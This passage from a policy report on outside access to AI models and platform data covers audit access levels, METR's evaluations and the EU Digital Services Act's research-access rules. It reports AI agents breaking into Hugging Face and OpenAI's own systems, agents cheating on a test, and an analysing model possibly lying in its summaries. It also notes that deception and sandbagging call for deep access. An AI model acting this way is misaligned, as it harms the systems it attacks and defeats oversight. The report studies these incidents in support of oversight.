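The study undermines the assumption that each extra level of access makes an audit better, but it cannot settle the argument that Casper and colleagues started. The classifiers in the first two audits took only five inputs. The study tested access to a view of internal activity, while much of the case for white-box access concerns retraining a model or altering its internal state. Its measure of computing power also excludes running the audited model, and just reading Llama's hidden layers took two or three high-end graphics processors.

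### When more queries can replace deeper access

A made-up example shows why the fairness audit and the search for falsified responses gave such different results. Suppose a bank uses a language model to recommend whether to approve loan applications. The model computes a probability of approval for each application, then randomly answers yes or no according to that probability. It recommends approving 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, a gap of ten percentage points.

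An auditor who sees only the answers and submits *n* applications from each group can estimate the gap with a standard error of √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / *n*). The standard error is about ten percentage points with 50 applications per group, which is as large as the gap itself, and about one point with 5,000.

Now suppose the bank also reveals the probabilities, and that within each group they vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error becomes √((0.2² + 0.2²) / *n*), which falls to one percentage point with about 800 applications per group. The auditor needs some 4,200 fewer queries per group but learns nothing that the extra queries would not have revealed. A bank that wanted to keep the probabilities private could therefore make the audit just as precise by allowing roughly six times as many queries.

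The exchange fails if the bank cheats. For some rejected applicants in group B, it sends back the answer that the model gave to a similar but slightly stronger application. These approvals look plausible to the auditor, and five thousand more queries only make the estimate converge on the wrong gap. To catch the bank, the auditor needs evidence of the input the model processed, such as early internal activity that corresponds to an income of $38,000 when the application says $30,000. Once the auditor can see such mismatches, more queries help again because they show how often the bank switched applications.

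How deep an auditor's access must go also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues replaced an input with the nearest one that had the opposite answer, the model's raw score exposed the swap almost every time, because such inputs were unusually close to the dividing line between yes and no. Access to the deeper layers became necessary only when they chose substitutes that matched the model's original confidence. Legislators cannot know in advance how carefully developers will cheat.

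A determined developer could falsify the internal activity too, although faking consistent activity across many layers is harder than changing a yes to a no. Letting auditors run a verified copy of the model themselves would be safer. For a model already on the market, auditors could also send their queries through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer would not know which answers to falsify. This would not require deeper access, but auditors would need a safe harbour in case the developer discovered and closed the accounts.

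### The objection that access is not evidence

By September 2026 several leading companies had committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. In response, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examined how to ensure that the results are useful. The objection in its title is sound, because an evaluator can have access to every internal signal and still run a test that does not support the conclusion drawn from it.

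One remedy is to tie each test to a precise claim. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) proposes treating evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what they measured and which claims the measurements support. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* similarly recommends that policymakers check the claim about a system, what was tested, and the evidence connecting the two. Suppose a model hides no errors in five hundred coding tasks. That result is still statistically compatible with the model hiding an error in one of every 170 tasks. It is also little evidence of how the model behaves in three months of unsupervised work for the company's engineers, which is what the university team wanted to know.

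There may be no suitable test for the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. When a model does well on a benchmark of good behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training only taught it to do well on that benchmark. The poor results on unfamiliar lies are a small example of this difficulty.

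If there is no agreed method, other experts need to be able to judge the method an evaluator used, so a confidential verdict is worth less. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to treat it as expired when those conditions change, because an update to the model or the software around it can make last month's result misleading.

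None of this justifies withholding access. Researchers need frontier models to develop better tests for them, so requiring proven methods before granting access would delay those methods. However, a mandate that only grants access could leave the public knowing who evaluated the models but little about what they learned.

### Which mandates the findings favour

The findings support a law that grants outsiders the resources they need to answer their particular question. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. The difference between Gemma and Mistral suggests that a statute listing particular layers or signals would become outdated. The law could instead guarantee a minimum and let outsiders apply for more by explaining why they need it.

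That minimum could be shallow for research on discrimination and everyday reliability. Researchers would mainly need large query allowances, funding for computing power and protection for their accounts. A developer could grant this to hundreds of researchers with little risk to its secrets. The hospital from the earlier example would benefit most from such a rule, because researchers can measure how often a product makes mistakes on patient records mostly by running enough records through it. A start-up could use the same allowances to have outsiders compare its product with an incumbent's.

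Testing for deception, sandbagging and hidden abilities calls for something closer to the second or third access level, where evaluators can study the model's internal signals, retrain it, and have enough time to do both. Fewer people could have this access, and they would need it during development as well as just before release. To check a company's claims about its own conduct, auditors would need access to its records and staff, and some way to confirm that the model they are given is the one the company uses.

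A law that provided only this deeper access, to a few evaluators, would not help other researchers answer the everyday questions that need only enough queries.

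## What happens when the labs decide who gets access?

During 2026 the leading labs let a few outsiders study unreleased models and internal records, though no law required it. The labs had a say in what those outsiders could examine and publish. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, carried out two of these projects and was unusually open about their terms.

### METR's two projects

In a pilot in early 2026, METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human permission. It published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on the pilot in May. That summer, METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

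| | Four-company pilot | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Period examined | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Models | The companies' most capable internal models, with their full chains of thought | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Records | Non-public information about capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress | About 1,300 agent transcripts, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged |
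| Company's power over the text | Could remove or anonymise non-public information about itself | Could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |

No company could veto the pilot's public report as a whole. METR called this a meaningful improvement over earlier contracts, which had required it to submit some reports for approval. Before the public report, METR wrote a private one for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could use in the public version. The companies also saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

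A company could leave the pilot silently and for any reason until it had approved some of its information for publication. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth began and withdrew. In a larger scheme, this rule could distort the results. Suppose ten developers join, three of them have serious problems, and two of those three leave after reading their private reports. The public report would then show serious problems at one in eight developers, when the actual figure was three in ten.

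METR also admitted that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the admission does not show that any of them are wrong. Leaving out a claim you cannot defend is ordinary editing. METR's reluctance to compare companies is a bigger loss for outsiders. The hospital in the earlier example needs to know which developer controls its models better, and METR had seen inside four developers but avoided ranking them. A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

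OpenAI set tighter limits on the Hugging Face investigation. The original plan was two days at its offices, and the three researchers began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them an overlapping set of almost 1,200 transcripts. METR says the return visits substantially deepened its understanding of the incident.

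Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones that METR had proposed in public. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. METR's answer was largely yes. An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to break into in the intended way, which pushed agents towards cheating. The question was fair, but the answer could shift some of the blame to the test's designers.

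The agreement left out other questions METR had proposed, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period under review. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Even with complete access, three people could not have finished one in six days.

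OpenAI said it withheld the main model because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. It also removed details of how it had trained the model. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, apart from these changes and the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

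METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that same model. METR found some of the model's summaries too charitable to the agents and could not rule out that the model had lied. A university team would have needed the same free credits from OpenAI to do this work.

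METR also worried that its conduct might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry would affect even an evaluator with no stake in its own access, because anyone who wants voluntary investigations to continue has a reason to make them tolerable for the company.

Some commenters under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the report's version on the forum LessWrong, harshly criticized OpenAI's terms. One refused to call the report independent and wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents. Another thought the report was much better than having only the company's version. Both have a point, because OpenAI's terms were too restrictive for a full investigation, but without its invitation the public would have had no outside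 account.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlighted Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

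OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said he would welcome evaluators with employee-level access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the idea. The pledges came during a wave of public alarm about AI, and none was legally binding. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that they might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

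The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among those who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on 18 September. Besides the terms on editorial control, ownership and pay, the signatories want embedded evaluators to have:

- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff
- a direct line to the company's board
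- protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report
- no other significant commercial business with the company

The signatories would let companies redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. METR's pilot would not have met these conditions, because its participants could remove any non-public information about themselves. The signatories also describe embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, not a replacement.

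On the day the letter came out, Anthropic announced that it had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty will test models and their safeguards, and that embedded evaluators can watch models during training. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

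Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is also paying the firm that will evaluate it, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better.

The choice is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on commercial ties. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership to bring Claude to large companies and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Faculty may still do honest work, and Accenture knows more than a small nonprofit about how businesses use AI. But Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract if its relationship with Anthropic ended. Nonprofit evaluators face suspicion too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects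 that many of the Forum's members employ former lab staff and depend on charities funded by investors in AI companies.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators working inside a lab could take its secrets to rivals.

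*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes replies from both companies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. But it reserves the right to review and approve reports from firms still new to its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally redacts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

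These replies qualify the story but do not refute it. Anthropic's exception for new firms could cover much of the work it promised in September, because embedded evaluation is new. OpenAI's rule depends on what counts as a large cut. METR had to make a similar judgement in its pilot, and companies removed some supporting details without any note in the public report.

The labs' position may also have changed during the talks. According to Stan, the two sources said both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Stan adds that Reuters saw a contract under which some labs already let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If so, at least some labs find such terms acceptable.

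This dispute could arise even under the terms in Hinton's letter, since they allow redactions for intellectual property. Someone with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, information about how OpenAI trained its internal model is valuable to competitors, but it may also explain why the agents attacked.

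The companies and evaluators have discussed two ways to prevent leaks. Lab employees could watch embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one lab could agree not to work at another at the same time. Observers would make it harder for staff to speak freely. A strict ban on working at two labs at once would make it difficult for one team to compare labs, which METR's four-company pilot made possible.

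### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine researchers at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

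The public facts do not settle who is right. A company may have good reason to act against employees who share information outside agreed channels, since it is unlikely to open its files to evaluators without such channels. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who are unsure what they may say will probably tell the next evaluator less. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter does not solve this problem. Its signatories want candid conversations with staff, but their condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators.

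### Researchers who have no agreement with a lab

Most researchers never receive an invitation from a lab to study its models, so they have to accept the same terms of service as customers. These terms typically forbid getting around safeguards or requesting prohibited content, but safety research often requires both. For example, researchers testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon have to ask it for that help.

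A company's automatic filters cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker. Even METR had trouble with OpenAI's cyberattack filters until OpenAI gave the team a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Researchers who lose an account also cannot repeat their own tests. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its image generator would reproduce images from films.

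Researchers may also fear a lawsuit. In 2024 OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, after the newspaper produced evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI, so this was not a typical research dispute. But a doctoral student could reasonably choose another topic after reading that a company might describe prompting its chatbot as hacking.

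In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections for researchers. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting problems, and the second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts from suspension. To provide the technical safe harbour, a company could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, decide who qualifies as a researcher, or it could offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions. Longpre and colleagues considered companies' own access programmes a poor substitute, partly because the company chooses who takes part.

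A safe harbour does not require a company to read what researchers send it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect the people who send them. It also proposed a way to pass reports to other affected companies, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

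OpenAI is the clearest example of a leading lab adopting part of the 2024 proposal. After seeing an early draft, it extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. They found that other companies' legal protections at the time generally covered only conventional security research, such as finding a way into other customers' accounts, and not tests for bias or dangerous advice. A company that promises not to sue can still close a researcher's account, so the technical half of the proposal matters just as much.

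A full safe harbour would make it much safer for the university team to work on released models. It would also protect researchers who compare products for buyers, which METR avoided doing.

### Speed, depth and goodwill

Voluntary access can be fast. OpenAI and METR agreed to the Hugging Face investigation on 29 July, the researchers started work at OpenAI's offices that evening, and METR published its report four weeks later. A contested legal request could easily have taken longer to produce even the first documents.

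Voluntary access can also go deeper than laws have required. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that deep access in the four-company pilot let METR state limits on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. In a separate project that an Anthropic employee started, a METR researcher worked inside the company for weeks with access to its internal systems. A legal duty might not produce that kind of help, because staff complying with an order tend to answer only what they are asked.

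Labs can also change the terms as a project develops. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI raised the amount of text METR could process with its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The drafters of a statute would not have known to require this, because nobody had yet needed to search so many agents' records at once.

However, all of these examples come from companies that agreed to take part. A company with more to hide has more reason to refuse, and even a willing one can choose when to let outsiders in. The break-in at Hugging Face was already public when OpenAI invited METR, so refusing outside review would have looked bad. OpenAI had much less reason to invite outsiders to study a problem nobody else knew about.

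A law could keep much of the benefit by guaranteeing a minimum and leaving companies free to offer more. For instance, it could specify which incidents require an outside investigation and stop the company from choosing the questions. Cautious lawyers might treat the minimum as the maximum, so that companies stop volunteering anything else. But the generous terms of 2026 are also fragile, since they depend partly on public alarm that may fade.

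Some developers may prefer a legal requirement to give access. A lab that lets outside researchers in when its rivals don't takes on costs and a risk of leaks that they avoid, so it has a commercial reason to want the same duty for everyone. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation alongside the steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

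## How does the EU's data-access law for online platforms work, and has it delivered?

For years, social media researchers relied on companies' goodwill for access to data, as outside evaluators of AI models do now. The EU replaced that goodwill with a legal right to data in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Since 2023, some researchers have used Article 40 to collect publicly visible platform data. A second route, for internal data, opened in October 2025, but regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026.

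### Why voluntary access fell short

Facebook provided the two best-known examples. In 2018 a group of academics founded Social Science One to pass the company's data to independent researchers, and in 2020 Facebook released a large data set on the links its users had shared. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had just published. The company admitted that it had left out American users whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its US users, and blamed a technical error. By then researchers had been working with the data for a year and a half.

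Meta, Facebook's parent company, also worked with 17 outside academics on studies of how its platforms affected the 2020 US election. Meta could not veto their papers, but its own staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who observed the project as an outsider, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against copying it. He pointed out that researchers cannot ask for data they do not know a company holds, and that the company has little reason to tell them.

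Companies could also end the access. X, formerly Twitter, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers widely used to follow public posts.

### The route to public data

Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that reach more than 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. They range from Facebook to Booking.com, and in August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT, classifying it as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

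Paragraph 12 of the article covers data that is already public, such as posts and comments. A study of an election campaign may need a million posts, and platforms often block automated collection or charge for it. Under paragraph 12, a researcher applies directly to the platform, which must give access without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible.

According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), both universities and nonprofit groups can apply for access. Researchers must be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and take only what they need. They may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, interference with elections, and harm to minors or public health.

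The platform that a researcher wants to study makes the first decision on these applications. A refused researcher can complain or sue. The Commission does not rule on individual refusals, but it can open proceedings against a platform if complaints point to a wider problem.

### The route to internal data

Paragraph 4 gives that decision to a regulator and covers data the public cannot see, such as which posts a platform showed to teenagers. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, but only the latter can approve the application. Most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the decision usually falls to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025.

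According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, each applicant has to show:

- affiliation with a research organisation
- independence from commercial interests
- who funds the research
- the ability to keep the data secure and confidential
- that the data, and the period requested, are necessary and proportionate
- that the research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU and assess what platforms do about them
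- a commitment to publish the results free of charge

Because vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests, a platform's rivals should not be able to use the law to see its data. Rivals can still read whatever those researchers publish, so the duty to publish determines how far the law narrows the knowledge gap between platforms and everyone else.

If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the platform a reasoned request, which is a formal demand that describes the data and sets the conditions and the start and end dates of access. Researchers do not have to negotiate with the platform themselves.

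### How a platform can object

A platform has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend a request. It can do so if it does not have access to the data, or if providing the data may seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. In both cases platforms "cannot simply say no" (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026, *Open Sesame?*) and must propose another means of access or other data that would be sufficient for the research.

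Suppose researchers ask TikTok for the results of its tests on how prominently to recommend live streams before an election. TikTok replies that the results would show rivals how its recommendation system works. It must then offer an alternative, such as letting the researchers analyse the results on a secure computer from which they cannot copy them, or giving them less detailed figures. The coordinator considers whether TikTok has substantiated the risk, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the safeguards in the original request already prevent it. It can then keep or change the request.

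The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets the rules for weighing these objections. Under it, platforms cannot automatically refuse access because of commercial considerations such as trade secrets, but these are a reason to change how they provide the data, for instance by adding confidentiality requirements. Platforms could still exploit the option to offer substitute data, because a coordinator may find it hard to tell whether better data exists.

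### What the delegated act settled

Paragraph 4 could not work without the delegated act, which the Commission adopted in July 2025 and which took effect on 29 October. The table shows how long each step can take, including the two 15-day limits in the Digital Services Act itself.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, longer if it gives reasons |
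| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and start | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Coordinator and platform | Up to 40 working days |

If every step took the full time allowed, the process would take about eight months from the application to the end of mediation, or about five if the coordinator refused to mediate. Mediation does not bind the coordinator, and the platform pays for it. However, a platform can go to court at any point, and the act sets no deadline for that.

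The delegated act also gives examples of data that researchers can request, including what individual users saw and how they reacted, the data behind recommendations, advertising prices, results of tests on new features, and records of changes to moderation systems. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, which partly answers Wagner's objection about unknown data. The catalogues need not be complete, but researchers can also request data missing from them.

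Other provisions address problems that arise once researchers have access. Platforms must explain how to read the data, and they cannot restrict standard analysis software unless the coordinator's request includes that restriction. If the coordinator requires a secure environment for the data, it must obtain documents showing that the environment has enough computing power for the project.

### The first applications

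By 19 May 2026 coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained data, though a Commission official said regulators were getting closer to granting access.

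Four months later they still had not approved an application, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a conference talk on 16 September. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarized the talk the same day.

One applicant, the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search, and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the links. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that the summaries could deprive news publishers of the readers who keep them in business. Google has these figures, but publishers can see only the traffic to their own sites. AlgorithmWatch applied to the German coordinator in the first week of the new rules, and by mid-September it had waited more than ten months without getting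 the data.

AlgorithmWatch had already applied in February 2024, on the day paragraph 4 was supposed to start working, for data on the use of chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections. The delegated act did not take effect for another 20 months, long after the vote.

### A refusal on five of seven counts

A Dutch team's application shows what can go wrong. The legal scholar Catalina Goanta, the computer scientist Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague wanted to study the 2024 presidential election in Romania, where paid influencers and live streams on TikTok seemed to have helped some candidates unfairly. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect, and for internal data such as the content users had reported and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

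As Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don’t succeed*, recount, they applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. The Irish regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. It found that they had failed to:

- prove that they qualified as vetted researchers
- say enough about their independence from commercial interests
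- show that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements
- justify the data and the periods they had asked for
- explain what they would publish, given the need to protect personal data

The remaining two of the regulator's seven criteria are funding and the purpose of the research. So the regulator seems to have accepted that the team was studying a systemic risk, and to have refused because of how the team documented the other five criteria.

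Some of the failures were avoidable. All three researchers worked full time at Dutch universities, but they sent proof of this in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. They had also assumed Dutch administrative law would govern the application, then learned that Irish law applied and that the Dutch coordinator's assessment was only an opinion.

Yet two of the applicants had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work, and they had prepared their security plans to the standard of their successful grant applications. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that applying is a legal procedure that requires a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They largely blamed themselves and defended strict safeguards for such sensitive data. Even so, if specialists in the law failed, most other researchers will probably fail too, at least at their first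 attempt.

### What happened to requests for public data

The public-data route has a longer record. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a research project based in Germany, asks researchers to report what happened to their applications. WIRED's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* (2026) gives its count in July as 46 applications, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14. The results varied widely by platform:

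| Platform | Period | Outcome | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | May 2024 | 4.7% accepted | European Commission |
| X | Up to July 2026 | 11 of 23 rejected | Researchers |
| TikTok | Second half of 2024 | 34% accepted | TikTok |
| TikTok | First half of 2025 | 76% accepted | TikTok |
| TikTok | Up to July 2026 | 11 of 13 accepted | Researchers |
| YouTube | Second half of 2024 | 33% accepted | YouTube |
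| YouTube | First half of 2025 | 61% accepted | YouTube |

LK Seiling, who coordinates the project and co-wrote *Open Sesame?*, told WIRED that the true rejection rate is probably higher, because reporting is voluntary. TikTok's own figures are consistent with that, although they cover a different period. In the researchers' reports, the average wait was 69 days for X, 32 for TikTok and 13 for YouTube, but only three reports concerned YouTube.

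These rates also leave out researchers who never applied. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), a survey and interview study, found that many researchers did not know the programmes existed, objected to their terms or did not want the data on offer. Most of those who had applied were still waiting or had been turned down.

Approval does not guarantee good data either. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached their duty to give researchers adequate access to public data. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) notes that the Commission cited burdensome procedures, and tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. TikTok told WIRED that it considers its tools compliant and that researchers can collect up to 100,000 videos and comments a day. That limit would be ample for a study of one hashtag, but collecting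 five million comments would take 50 days.

### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access to public data. The details became public in January 2026, when Republicans on a US House committee published the decision as evidence of European censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) points out that X was already selling this data to anyone for $5,000 a month.

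For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It later told the Commission that three employees worked on applications part-time. X often asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on another. It gave them two weeks to reply to its questions but repeatedly left their questions unanswered for more than a month.

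X also read the law narrowly, turning down researchers outside the EU and arguing that a study of how people misuse X was not about the platform's own systems. The Commission rejected both positions. It decided that researchers don't need an institution or an EU address to get public data, that access must be free, and that X cannot forbid eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public pages automatically with their own software).

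The ruling on scraping may prove the most useful. Researchers who can scrape data themselves do not have to wait for the platform's approval, and they can check the data it provides. X can still block software it does not recognise, and researchers must then prove they are eligible to regain access.

X appealed to the EU courts in February 2026, calling the investigation "incomplete and superficial". In July the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its screening, make access free and lift its restrictions on scraping, and gave it six months to carry it out. If X meets that deadline, researchers will have waited more than three years for the access the law provided for in 2023.

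Some researchers have gone to court themselves, but even a successful case can take up much of an election campaign. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, asked X in April 2024 for data on debate before Germany's next federal election. X refused in November, the group sued in February 2025, and a court ruled that X should have granted access. X then refused the same group data on Hungary's election. A Berlin court said that the group should have sued in Ireland, and the group had to win an appeal before its case could continue.

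### The dispute over what counts as data

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to "data" but never defines the word, and the delegated act lists only examples. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this, preferring to read "data" as anonymous, aggregated figures in ready-made sets. Many scholars, especially in the humanities, have a broader understanding that could include documents and individual posts.

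The Dutch team, for example, could use counts of removed posts to measure how much political content TikTok took down, but it would need TikTok's internal guidelines to judge whether moderators had followed the company's own rules. A platform could argue that such guidelines are not data.

The delegated act favours the broader reading. Its examples include individual users' histories and records of changes to moderation systems, neither of which fits a definition limited to aggregated figures. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) also argues for reading the access provisions broadly. But the examples do not settle every case, and since no coordinator has yet sent a platform a request, none has had to decide an objection on this point.

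### Why the vetted route started slowly

Applications have so far stalled with the regulators, and platforms have not had to use their right to object on trade secret grounds. Platforms have still contributed to the lack of approvals, for example by publishing data catalogues so thin that researchers have to guess what to ask for. Klinger and colleagues praise the catalogue of XNXX, a pornography site, as a better example than Meta's.

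A single national regulator, Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, also has to handle most of the applications. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, cites survey evidence of strong interest in the vetted route. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) asked 116 researchers what data they expected to request and what obstacles they faced. About a year later, coordinators across the EU had received only 49 applications. An application can cover a team, and not everyone who answers a survey plans to apply, but the regulator could still face many more applications if the first ones succeed.

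Researchers face other obstacles before they apply. They need secure systems that many universities lack, and a separate application for each platform they want to compare. Klinger and colleagues also point out that researchers must document their funding when they apply, but funders often want proof of access before they pay. The delegated act eases this problem slightly by letting applicants list funding that a funder is still considering.

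The early applicants also had little guidance. Coimisiún na Meán published its advice in February 2026, the same month it refused the Dutch team. Later applicants can learn from that refusal, and coordinators now go through several rounds of questions with researchers.

### How much time a new law deserves

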